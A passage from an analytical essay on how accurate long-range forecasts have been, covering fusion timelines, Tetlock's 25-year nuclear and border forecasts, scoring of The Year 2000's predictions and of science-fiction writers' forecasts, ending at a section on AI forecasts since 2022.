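Some of ITER's delay came from engineering faults. Large sections of the reactor vessel did not fit together precisely enough to weld, and cooling pipes had cracked. The pandemic held up suppliers, and dividing the manufacturing among seven partners made every problem harder to solve. Members sometimes paid late too, so ITER is an imperfect test of what happens when money is plentiful, but it does show that committing the money was not enough to keep to the schedule.

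Recent work has gone better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reported that they installed the seventh in November and expect to finish the last two in the first half of 2027. These gains are relative to a schedule that already includes the earlier delays.

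### Dates from private fusion companies

Private companies promise results sooner. *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026) reports that Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Helion Energy and TAE Technologies all say they will deliver commercial plants by the early 2030s. Helion's plan to supply electricity to Microsoft by 2028 has the earliest prominent date, which TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) repeated in September.

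The companies have already missed some of their earlier targets. In 2021 Helion expected that its next prototype would, in 2024, generate more electricity than it used. No fusion experiment had done so by September 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026). That month, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company was hedging on its timeline. Commonwealth has kept the same date for a power plant since 2018 but moved the energy target for its test reactor from 2025 to 2027. Its engineers now have two fewer years to turn the results into a plant, so either the original schedule had slack or the company has become less likely to meet the final date.

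A company's target date also helps it raise money. Fusion companies raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, and Helion's latest funding round grew to $500 million a week after Neuhauser's report (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). Early dates can therefore be partly self-fulfilling, but an executive who needs investors has a reason to publish the earliest date that sounds credible.

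### When a date is a plan

President Kennedy set the most famous deadline of this kind in May 1961, when he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. Only one American had been to space by then, on a flight of 15 minutes. Congress raised the space agency's budget from about 1% of federal spending to more than 4% in 1966, and astronauts landed in July 1969. People remember this pledge because the country met it, so anyone who judged political deadlines by the Moon landing alone would trust them far too much. In 1973 President Nixon invoked the Moon programme when he promised that the United States would meet its own energy needs by 1980, which it did not. Later governments promised to return astronauts to the Moon by 2020 and then by 2024, and missed both dates.

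A planned date becomes a forecast only when someone also estimates how likely people are to carry out the plan. Suppose an official in 1976 thought that the aggressive fusion path had a 50% chance of producing a reactor by 1998 if Congress funded it, and no chance otherwise. If the official put the chance of funding at 20%, the overall chance of a reactor by 1998 would be 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. The official could reasonably have used 1998 to plan laboratories and budgets while expecting no reactor by then. If 1998 passed without a reactor, no one could tell from that alone whether the official had been wrong about Congress, wrong about the physics, or right about both.

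Investment was easier to sustain in the chip industry than in fusion. Each generation of chips earned money within a few years, and any company that stopped investing would lose customers to its rivals. A fusion programme had nothing to sell until the work was finished, so its supporters had to persuade Congress to fund it every year, which became harder after oil prices fell in the 1980s. Moore's 1975 forecast was accurate partly because he understood the technology and partly because companies increased their research effort 18-fold to keep up with the forecast.

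## Nuclear weapons and borders: political forecasts over 25 years

Estimates of what governments will do, such as whether Congress would fund the 1976 fusion plan, rest mostly on judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades testing how good such judgements are. Between 1984 and 2003, he ran forecasting contests in which 284 officials, professors, journalists and other experts made about 28,000 predictions. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the experts divided ten points among the outcomes.

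Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually lost to simple rules that extended past trends. Experts who relied on one big theory did worse than those who drew on many. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) concluded in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that forecasters with a doctorate or a professorship were almost no more accurate than an attentive reader of a good newspaper could be.

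Most of those questions looked ahead five years or less. A small side project went much further.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people about 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries. They estimated how likely each was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, and confirm it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people and added 40 about borders, such as whether a region would break away or a war would move a frontier. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reported the results in 2023.

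Forecasters largely decided for themselves whether they were specialists. In 1988, four said that a good part of their career had involved nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries). In 1997, Tetlock asked people to claim expertise only if they had written on the topic, and 11 did so for proliferation and 9 for borders. The others were well-educated generalists. Everyone spent about a minute per country and chose probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

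The researchers picked things that change slowly to give forecasters a reasonable chance. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and so counted twice, which made the answer yes to 5 of the 42 nuclear questions, or 12%. Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases, or 23%.

### Accuracy at 5, 10 and 25 years

The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better). The last column shows the score of an imaginary forecaster who knew how many changes would happen, but not where, and gave every case the same probability. Nobody could have known the number of changes in 1988 or 1997, so beating this forecaster takes some skill.

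| Subject and lead time | Specialists | Generalists | Always "no change" | Knew the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

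At 25 years, the nuclear specialists scored half as high as the imaginary forecaster. On borders, specialists and generalists did equally well, and their advantage over the imaginary forecaster shrank from about a third at 5 and 10 years to about an eighth at 25 years.

Scores get worse with lead time partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five. A measure that avoids this problem is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where a change happened than to one where it didn't, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report that the nuclear specialists' score fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, and the generalists' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

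These numbers are impressive, but the nuclear result depends on three countries. The researchers' statistical test suggests that chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap between specialists and generalists. But the test treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and lead time as separate observations, even though many concern the same country over overlapping periods. India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974, so forecasters only had to judge whether it would test again and declare itself a nuclear power. Tetlock and his colleagues acknowledge the small samples, the crude measure of expertise and the rushed answers, and say they were surprised to find anything worth publishing.

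### Why expertise helped with bombs but not borders

Specialists gave the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons an average chance of 71% to 75% of doing so over 25 years, while generalists gave them 51% to 54%. Specialists also gave lower probabilities than generalists to most of the countries that stayed non-nuclear, so they were not simply more alarmed. When specialists put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Both groups gave Iran about even odds.

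In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, one of three commentaries on the study, Poast suggests that nuclear proliferation is technical enough for a well-informed newspaper reader to miss important facts and underestimate how hard it is to build a bomb. Understanding border disputes takes less technical knowledge. In another commentary, the political scientist Daniel Treisman proposes that expertise helps most when causes are fairly regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for them. Borders change for many different reasons, and few people are experts on both Quebec and Sri Lanka.

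Etel Solingen, the third commentator, thought generalists had assumed that any capable country with dangerous neighbours would want a bomb, and had overlooked the domestic politics and sanctions that hold countries back. Tetlock and colleagues see some support for this in the forecasts for eight such countries, including Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. But generalists' estimates averaged four percentage points higher than specialists' both for those eight and for the 12 other places that never went nuclear, so generalists seem to have overestimated the risk nearly everywhere.

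One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea did so nine years after the forecast. Tetlock and colleagues chose this example knowing the outcome, but they believe most of the specialists reasoned the same way. These forecasts were largely about political decisions, which shows that human choices do not always make a 25-year forecast useless.

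### Extending a short forecast to a long one

Suppose an event has the same chance f of happening each year, whatever happened before. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − f, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − f)^T. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A risk of 1% a year becomes 9.6% over ten years, 22% over 25 and 63.4% over 100. People who add the yearly risks get 100% for the century, and people who average them get 1%.

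The forecasters' numbers differed from this formula by an average of 8 percentage points, and from simple addition by 10. But people who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years usually raised that figure too little for longer periods. Under the formula, a 20% chance over five years implies 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Tetlock and his colleagues think people stayed too close to their first number, which psychologists call anchoring. The proliferation specialists followed the formula most closely.

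The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table compares their average answers with what each group's own ten-year figure would imply if the risk stayed constant:

| Lead time | Specialists' estimate | Implied by their 10-year figure | Generalists' estimate | Implied by their 10-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | – | 13% | – |
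| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' estimates were nearly consistent, while the generalists raised theirs far too slowly. Averaging exaggerates the generalists' error, perhaps by a lot, because a few very high ten-year estimates can push up the implied figures.

The answer scale caused another error. Tetlock asked people to round any probability below 5% to zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros. A 4% chance over five years becomes 18% over 25, but a forecaster who rounds it to zero and then applies the formula will get zero for any period.

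The formula also gives the wrong answer when the yearly risk changes. The engineer in the hydrogen example gave the flight a 7% chance in the first three years. A constant yearly chance would imply 21% after ten years, but the engineer said 50%, because each year of work brings the flight closer. Uncertainty about the yearly risk makes the long-run chance lower than the formula implies. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the chance is 1% in the first year and 43% over a century, whereas a constant 1% risk would give 63%.

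### What forecasters lose by rounding

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues use this story to introduce a test of how much accuracy people lose when they replace numbers with vague words.

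The researchers used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock helped lead in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 forecasters answered 380 questions on topics such as elections, economic growth and weapons tests. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category and recalculated the Brier scores. With three categories, for example, forecasts of 70% and 95% both become 83%. Seven equal categories match a scale that American intelligence analysts have used, and three match "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence. Two categories match phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is probably true.

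| Average increase in Brier score | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people working in groups | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, had losses from rounding that look large partly because their scores were already so low. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 and a forecast of 7% scores 0.005, which is 12 times worse but still excellent. On the median question, rounding to seven categories raised superforecasters' scores by 10%, not 40%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme probabilities slightly improved the median score, so forecasts near 0% and 100% may often have been overconfident.

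Forecasters who had an hour of training, worked in teams or had more practice tended to be better at making useful fine distinctions, while education and skill with numbers made little difference. To check that the results did not come only from easy questions, the researchers set aside near-certain forecasts made in the last two weeks before a question closed and divided the rest into three groups by lead time. Rounding generally reduced accuracy in all three. But the average forecast came only 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues warn that their data cannot show whether precision helps over several years.

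A 25-year forecast looks about 120 times as far ahead. Tetlock's 25-year data also can't show whether finer probabilities help, because his forecasters could only answer in steps of 10 percentage points. Researchers would need about 350 independent events of each kind to have a good chance of showing that events given a 70% chance happen more often than events given 60%, and Tetlock had 82 questions in total.

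Rounding probabilities to the nearest 10% worsens a forecaster's average Brier score by only about 0.001, even if the exact probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The gap between specialists and generalists on nuclear weapons at 25 years was 0.03, about 30 times as large. For a question decades away, knowing the subject therefore probably matters much more than choosing between 63% and 65%. A forecaster who can't choose between 60% and 70% could give the whole range, which is called an imprecise probability.

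Still, numerical probabilities are more useful than vague words. The specialists gave Japan a 5% chance and Iraq a 37% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, and calling both "unlikely" would have hidden that difference. Differences between small probabilities also matter, since a 4% risk of a disaster may justify precautions that a 0.1% risk does not.

### Sceptics and meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues present their study as a contest between two camps. Radical sceptics think that small accidents change the course of history so quickly that long-range political forecasting is hopeless, and that any apparent success is luck. Moderate meliorists, who think forecasting can be improved, expect only some subjects to be predictable.

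Sceptics can object, and the researchers concede, that the questions were easy ones about slow-moving subjects in a calm period. Anyone who read the news could rule out a Swedish bomb, for example. Tetlock and his colleagues reply that specialists still beat generalists when they count only the three countries that went nuclear. That is a weak defence, because whoever gives higher probabilities will always score better if every event on the list happened. Their more convincing evidence is that the specialists stayed ahead when the researchers added Iran, and then Iraq, Libya and Syria, none of which got the bomb.

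The researchers want sceptics and meliorists to design studies together and state their predictions in advance, so that neither side can explain away unfavourable results. They suggest that, for forecasts beyond five years, sceptics might predict an expert advantage of 0 standard deviations, give or take 0.1, and meliorists 0.2, give or take 0.15. The nuclear specialists' advantage was 0.4. If both predictions follow a bell curve, a new finding of 0.4 would be about 800 times as likely under the meliorists' prediction as under the sceptics'. The existing result can't serve as this test, because the researchers proposed these numbers after seeing it.

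Forecasts need not become less accurate as lead time increases. Treisman's own research suggests that the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to predict over a long period than a short one. Global warming is also easier to predict over longer periods, up to about 40 years ahead.

Poast questions whether researchers should score simple yes-or-no forecasts, because good theories usually make conditional ones. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer forecast that Europe would return to major wars if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, and Western and Central European powers did not fight each other. Poast calls the forecast "quite accurate". That is too generous, because the forecast's condition was never met, as with the Imperial College projections.

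Sceptics have a stronger case when they point out that history happens only once. The nuclear specialists thought nuclear war less likely than the generalists did, and scored better because there was none. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 on that question against 0.73 for the generalists. The absence of war doesn't show whether the true risk was tiny or everyone was lucky.

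Tetlock and his colleagues also extended the trend in the scores and estimated that, even 100 years ahead, proliferation specialists would do better than someone who always says 50%. That is a very low bar for rare events. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, while always saying "no change" about nuclear weapons scored 0.12 at 25 years. The group's own 100-year forecasts of nuclear war come due in 2097.

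## The Year 2000 and the scoring of long-range technology forecasts

Tetlock's forecasters gave numerical probabilities on questions with definite answers. Most long-range technology forecasts come from books and reports whose writers gave no probabilities and often described the predicted event vaguely. Anyone who scores them decades later has to decide what the writers meant and how close a forecast must be to count as correct. The results depend heavily on those decisions and on which forecasts the scorer picks.

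### One hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most famous works of professional futurism. Kahn had become known as a nuclear strategist before co-founding the Hudson Institute, a think tank. The book lists 100 technical innovations as "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked the list after the deadline. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the method. Eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 meant a good one that had come true, and 3 meant one that might still come true. Ratings of 4 and 5 meant that the forecast was wrong or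 absurd. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication for homes and businesses, "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence.

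The pass mark was fairly strict. If five judges gave a forecast a 2 and three gave it a 3, it averaged about 2.4 and failed, even though most of the judges thought it had come true.

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He attributes the difference to computing and communication equipment already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. Falling costs also made further innovation cheaper and let more people contribute to it, which kept the trend going.

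This fits the evidence from solar panels, whose costs also followed a long trend. But lasting trends are easier to pick out in hindsight. Passenger aircraft had also become much faster by 1967, but apart from Concorde and its Soviet rival, they got no faster after that. The wording may have helped too, since "pervasive business use of computers" is easier to satisfy than a forecast of a particular machine.

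### How confident were Kahn and Wiener?

Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each innovation, "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Being right 45% of the time falls short of that confidence, though it would be a good result if they had called each innovation a long shot.

Muehlhauser considers two readings of Kahn and Wiener's claim. They may have expected 90–95 of the 100 innovations to arrive on time, or they may have agreed only that 90–95 of them had a "great likelihood", which could mean a probability anywhere from about 65% to 90%. He prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which it describes as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 are probabilities between 17% and 83%. If those innovations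 were less likely than the first 100, Kahn and Wiener must have put each of the 100 above 83%.

On either reading they were overconfident. If they gave every innovation a 90% chance and 45 arrived, their Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Even at 65% each, the score would be 0.29. Some of the failures may be due to vague wording, since the judges disagreed most about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". But the judges would have had to count nearly twice as many forecasts as correct for a 90% probability to look calibrated.

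### Larger samples of forecasts

A single book may be unusually good or bad, so researchers have also pooled forecasts from many documents. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, including its method, affected its accuracy. They drew on about 300 forecasts that a consultancy had compiled for the US Defense Department. Only method and lead time had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they had shorter lead times. Expert forecasts were the most accurate about whether something would happen, while quantitative forecasts were the most accurate about when. Events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later.

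Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest. Fye and colleagues could not explain this from their data, but the steady trends Albright described would account for it.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy then paid the same consultancy, by then called Bryce Space and Technology, to study forecasts made ten or more years ahead, including ones about population, energy and the economy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) reports the results. Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000, such as *The Limits to Growth*, two NASA studies and *The Year 2000* itself. The analysts dropped one because it only quoted other people's forecasts. They extracted 769 forecasts from the remaining 16 and could check 435, of which 152, or 35%, were correct.

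Success varied with the method:

| Method | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Extending trends in data | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Judging trends without a formula | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 10 of 61 | 16% |

(Two other methods had fewer than ten forecasts each.)

The support for extending trends is weaker than it looks, because half of that method's successes came from one NASA document, *Outlook for Space*, where 19 of 28 forecasts were right. Without it, the method's success rate falls to 37%, about the same as for models. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at RAND. The table therefore compares a few documents as much as it compares methods.

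The expert forecasts also undermine the earlier finding that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. After Mullins removed 12 outliers, only 19 of the 58 events that experts predicted had come true, compared with 52 of the 78 predicted from trends in data. Experts may be worse at long lead times, or Gordon and Helmer may have asked unusually hard questions.

Some of the errors are odd because the forecasts appear to describe things that had already happened. One 1964 forecast was that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although American troops had carried bazookas since 1942. Kahn and Wiener forecast a population milestone for 2000 that had already been reached in 1965, two years before their book came out. A checker could reasonably conclude that the forecasters meant something else.

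Mullins agrees with Fye and colleagues that forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. However, Mullins could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened, which covered 236 of the 423 forecasts left after removing the outliers. This excludes forecasts of events that are overdue but still haven't happened. Some of the other 187 forecasts failed in a different way, such as by predicting that a condition would last when it didn't. But many must be of events that forecasters expected too soon, so the full set of forecasts was probably too early more often than too late. The informal online post *Futurism's Track Record* describes a similar impression from reading old predictions, that futurists judge fairly well what will be feasible but often expect it too early.

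### How close counts as correct

Mullins counted a forecast date as correct if the event happened within 30% of the lead time before or after that date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. For a forecast made in 1970 for 2000, the window ran from 1991 to 2009.

According to a 1972 forecast, the concentration of CO2 in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached that level in about 2005. The five-year error is 18% of the 28-year lead time, so the forecast is correct under the 30% rule but wrong under a 10% rule.

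A wider tolerance also makes it easier to succeed by luck. Mullins estimated how often a random guess would succeed by assuming that an event was equally likely in any year of a 59-year period, the sum of the longest lead time (36 years) and the largest error (23 years) in the trimmed data. If t is the lead time and x the tolerance, the window is 1 + 2xt years long, and the chance of success is roughly

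(1 + 2xt)/59.

Averaged over all lead times from 1 to 36 years, this gives:

| Tolerance | Window for a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 | Random guess succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1999–2001 | 8% |
| 30% | 1997–2003 | 21% |
| 50% | 1995–2005 | 33% |
| 100% | 1990–2010 | 60% |

A success rate of 35% would be impressive with a tolerance of 10% but dismal with a tolerance of 100%. Mullins reports that how the methods compared with a random guess stayed fairly stable until the tolerance moved by about 20% in either direction.

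The rule also affects the most surprising result in the study, that success did not fall with lead time. Applying the same formula to each group of forecasts, and assuming that lead times were spread evenly within it, gives the last column below:

| Lead time | Correct | Share correct | Random guess succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% | About 17% |
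| More than 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% | About 31% |

Forecasts ten years ahead did nearly three times as well as guessing, while those more than 20 years ahead did barely better than guessing. The success rate stayed level because the window for counting a forecast as correct grew with the lead time. Errors in years also grew roughly in proportion to the lead time, so this result conflicts much less than it appears to with the finding by Fye and colleagues that long-range forecasts were less accurate.

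The data don't support Mullins's conclusion that every method did better than guessing. The expert forecasts in the trimmed data succeeded 17% of the time, below the 21% benchmark for a random guess. The statistical test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and Mullins treated the lack of clear evidence that any method was worse as evidence that all were better. The 21% benchmark is also too low, because it includes lead times of one to nine years and the study had no forecasts that short. For the lead times studied, a random guess would succeed about 25% of the time.

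### Muehlhauser's case that these records teach little

The person who commissioned the study did not find it very informative. Muehlhauser (2019) concludes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it is hard to learn much of value from past long-range forecasts.

Vague wording is the most obvious problem. One 1964 forecast expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988 but gave no standard of reliability. Another expected a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, the early internet arrived in time, but if it means billions, the forecast was decades too early. Mullins's team gave common words fixed meanings, so that "soon" meant one to five years and "several" meant four to ten. This made the scoring consistent, but nobody knows whether the forecasters used the words that way.

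Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. Kahn and Wiener predicted how many Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000, but the people checking this found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 or over.

Few of the forecasters stated probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Mullins's rules treated any probability of 60% or more as a prediction that the event would happen, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always said 60% would have been scored wrong 40% of the time.

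There is also usually no baseline. A forecaster can get a high score by predicting only what everyone expects, and nobody asked ordinary educated people in 1967 what they thought of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations. Both of the larger studies used random guesses as a substitute, which Muehlhauser finds unconvincing. He seems right, because an event is not equally likely in every year, and some events never happen.

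Muehlhauser adds that forecasters had little reason to try hard, since he found no sign that anyone who wrote or funded even the most prominent studies ever checked the results. Nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random, so a difference between methods may be due to the people or questions involved.

It is also unclear how far old records apply to forecasts made now. Muehlhauser's colleagues at Open Philanthropy had trained in calibration and knew Tetlock's results, which should make them more accurate than forecasters in the 1960s. But they wrote their forecasts quickly, often in vague terms, about one-off events with no past frequency to start from.

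These objections are strong reasons not to treat 35% or 45% as a measure of how well people can forecast technology. They matter less for comparisons within one list. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and about other fields had the same authors, deadline and judges, so the gap between 80% and under 50% is harder to dismiss, especially since Fye and colleagues found a similar one. Muehlhauser also wrote before Tetlock published his 25-year results, which avoid several of these problems but concern politics, not technology.

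### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that people who make such predictions are usually wrong. In 2022, Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reported a test of that reply. He had asked the research group Arb to score predictions by three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for having guessed right.

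Arb ignored the fiction and searched 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. Scorers marked each prediction as right, wrong or unclear, and rated how far it departed from what people expected at the time. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead. The last three columns show how the hit rate depends on the unclear cases, which include near misses:

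| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Hit rate without unclear cases | If unclear means wrong | If unclear means right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw people running a business from Bali as easily as from London, but also thought fusion-powered factories might extract metals from the sea by 2000. Heinlein got only 1 of his 17 clearly scored difficult predictions right.

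Karnofsky calls Asimov's record quite impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad, and the overall picture "fine". He accepts that there is no numerical standard for "fine" and that others might judge the same predictions differently. His claim is more modest than the title suggests, since he thinks past forecasters were often overconfident but could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. He reads Kahn and Wiener's 45% in the same way.

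The scores may be enough to show that thinking about the distant future is not hopeless, but they are much weaker evidence about dates, because most of the predictions had no clear date. For those, Arb usually assumed the average lead time of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 25 predictions were about what technology could do, had a definite date and seemed difficult when the writer made them. Of those, 11 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were unclear. The scorers also judged difficulty decades later, when it is hard to ignore what happened.

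People can dispute individual grades as too harsh or too lenient. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner", and Arb marked this prediction wrong. A reader of Karnofsky's essay objected, presumably because Yuri Gagarin flew in space in 1961. The grade makes sense only if Heinlein meant routine travel.

In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried to replace the human scorers with language models that have since been superseded. Arb had taken 14 predictions from one newspaper article by Asimov, and the model took 15. Ten matched, and seven of those received the same score. Even the more consistent of the two models Spicer tried found anywhere from 12 to 17 predictions in different runs, so even the number of predictions in an article is uncertain. The agreement on scores is also less independent than it looks, because the model's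 grades were generally harsher than Arb's at first and Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring them closer.

### Dan Luu's harsher verdict

The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much worse verdict later in 2022. *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (Linch, 2022) reproduces his summary. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. He put the accuracy of the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon at 10%. Several others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score.

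Luu then looked at people he remembered as having good records. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Luu thinks accurate forecasters know their subject deeply and study their own mistakes, while poor ones apply one or two big ideas to everything. Tetlock found something similar about experts who rely on one big theory. But Luu chose the successful forecasters because they had succeeded, and he acknowledges that this may bias the comparison. Other people with the same habits may have failed without his noticing.

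Luu and Karnofsky reached different conclusions partly because of how they graded predictions. Luu took predictions as written and counted near misses as wrong. Kurzweil, for example, predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. If only the book-sized ones had caught on, a strict grader would mark the whole prediction wrong, while a lenient one might call it partly right.

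Other reviewers have scored Kurzweil much higher than Luu's 7%. Karnofsky cites a 2013 review of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009, which found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. A 2020 review of his predictions about 2019 found nearly three false or weakly false for each one that was true or weakly true, a hit rate of roughly 25%. The "weakly true" category allows partial credit that Luu did not give. The reviewers also scored different sets of predictions, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to grading.

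Differences in grading cannot explain the whole gap. Counting every unclear case as wrong lowers Asimov's hit rate only to 35%, still several times higher than Kurzweil's in Luu's grading. The rest of the gap probably comes from which forecasters the reviewers chose and what those forecasters chose to predict. Suppose a forecaster gets 90% of safe predictions right and 10% of bold ones. With 50 of each, the hit rate is 50%. With 10 safe predictions and 90 bold ones, the same forecaster, with the same skill, scores 18%. Kurzweil is known for bold predictions, whereas Caplan mostly bets against other people's unlikely ones. Caplan's 100% therefore shows good judgement about which bets to accept, but it does not show that he could predict when a technology will be invented.

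Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about what the record of past forecasts implies for new ones. Karnofsky argues that the science-fiction writers were guessing casually, while recent forecasts of advanced AI draw on surveys, long reports and training in calibration. He thinks that if casual guesses came true nearly half the time, careful ones deserve attention. According to Linch, Luu sees the poor record of futurists as evidence against current long-range predictions. In a comment on Linch's post, Zach Stein-Perlman replied that other people's bad forecasts should barely change anyone's view of a serious analysis they can examine themselves.

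Stein-Perlman's reply is reasonable when readers can check the steps of an argument. It helps less when the date depends on something nobody can check, such as how fast computing will get cheaper over the next 30 years. Careful forecasters can be more honest about the uncertainty in such a guess, but none of these reviews could test whether care makes the date more accurate, because the forecasts old enough to score rarely came with probabilities.

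## AI forecasts made since 2022, scored against events

Since 2022, researchers have collected large numbers of AI forecasts that state probabilities or exact values. Many looked only one to three years ahead, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to score them. Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve, though not in every case.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

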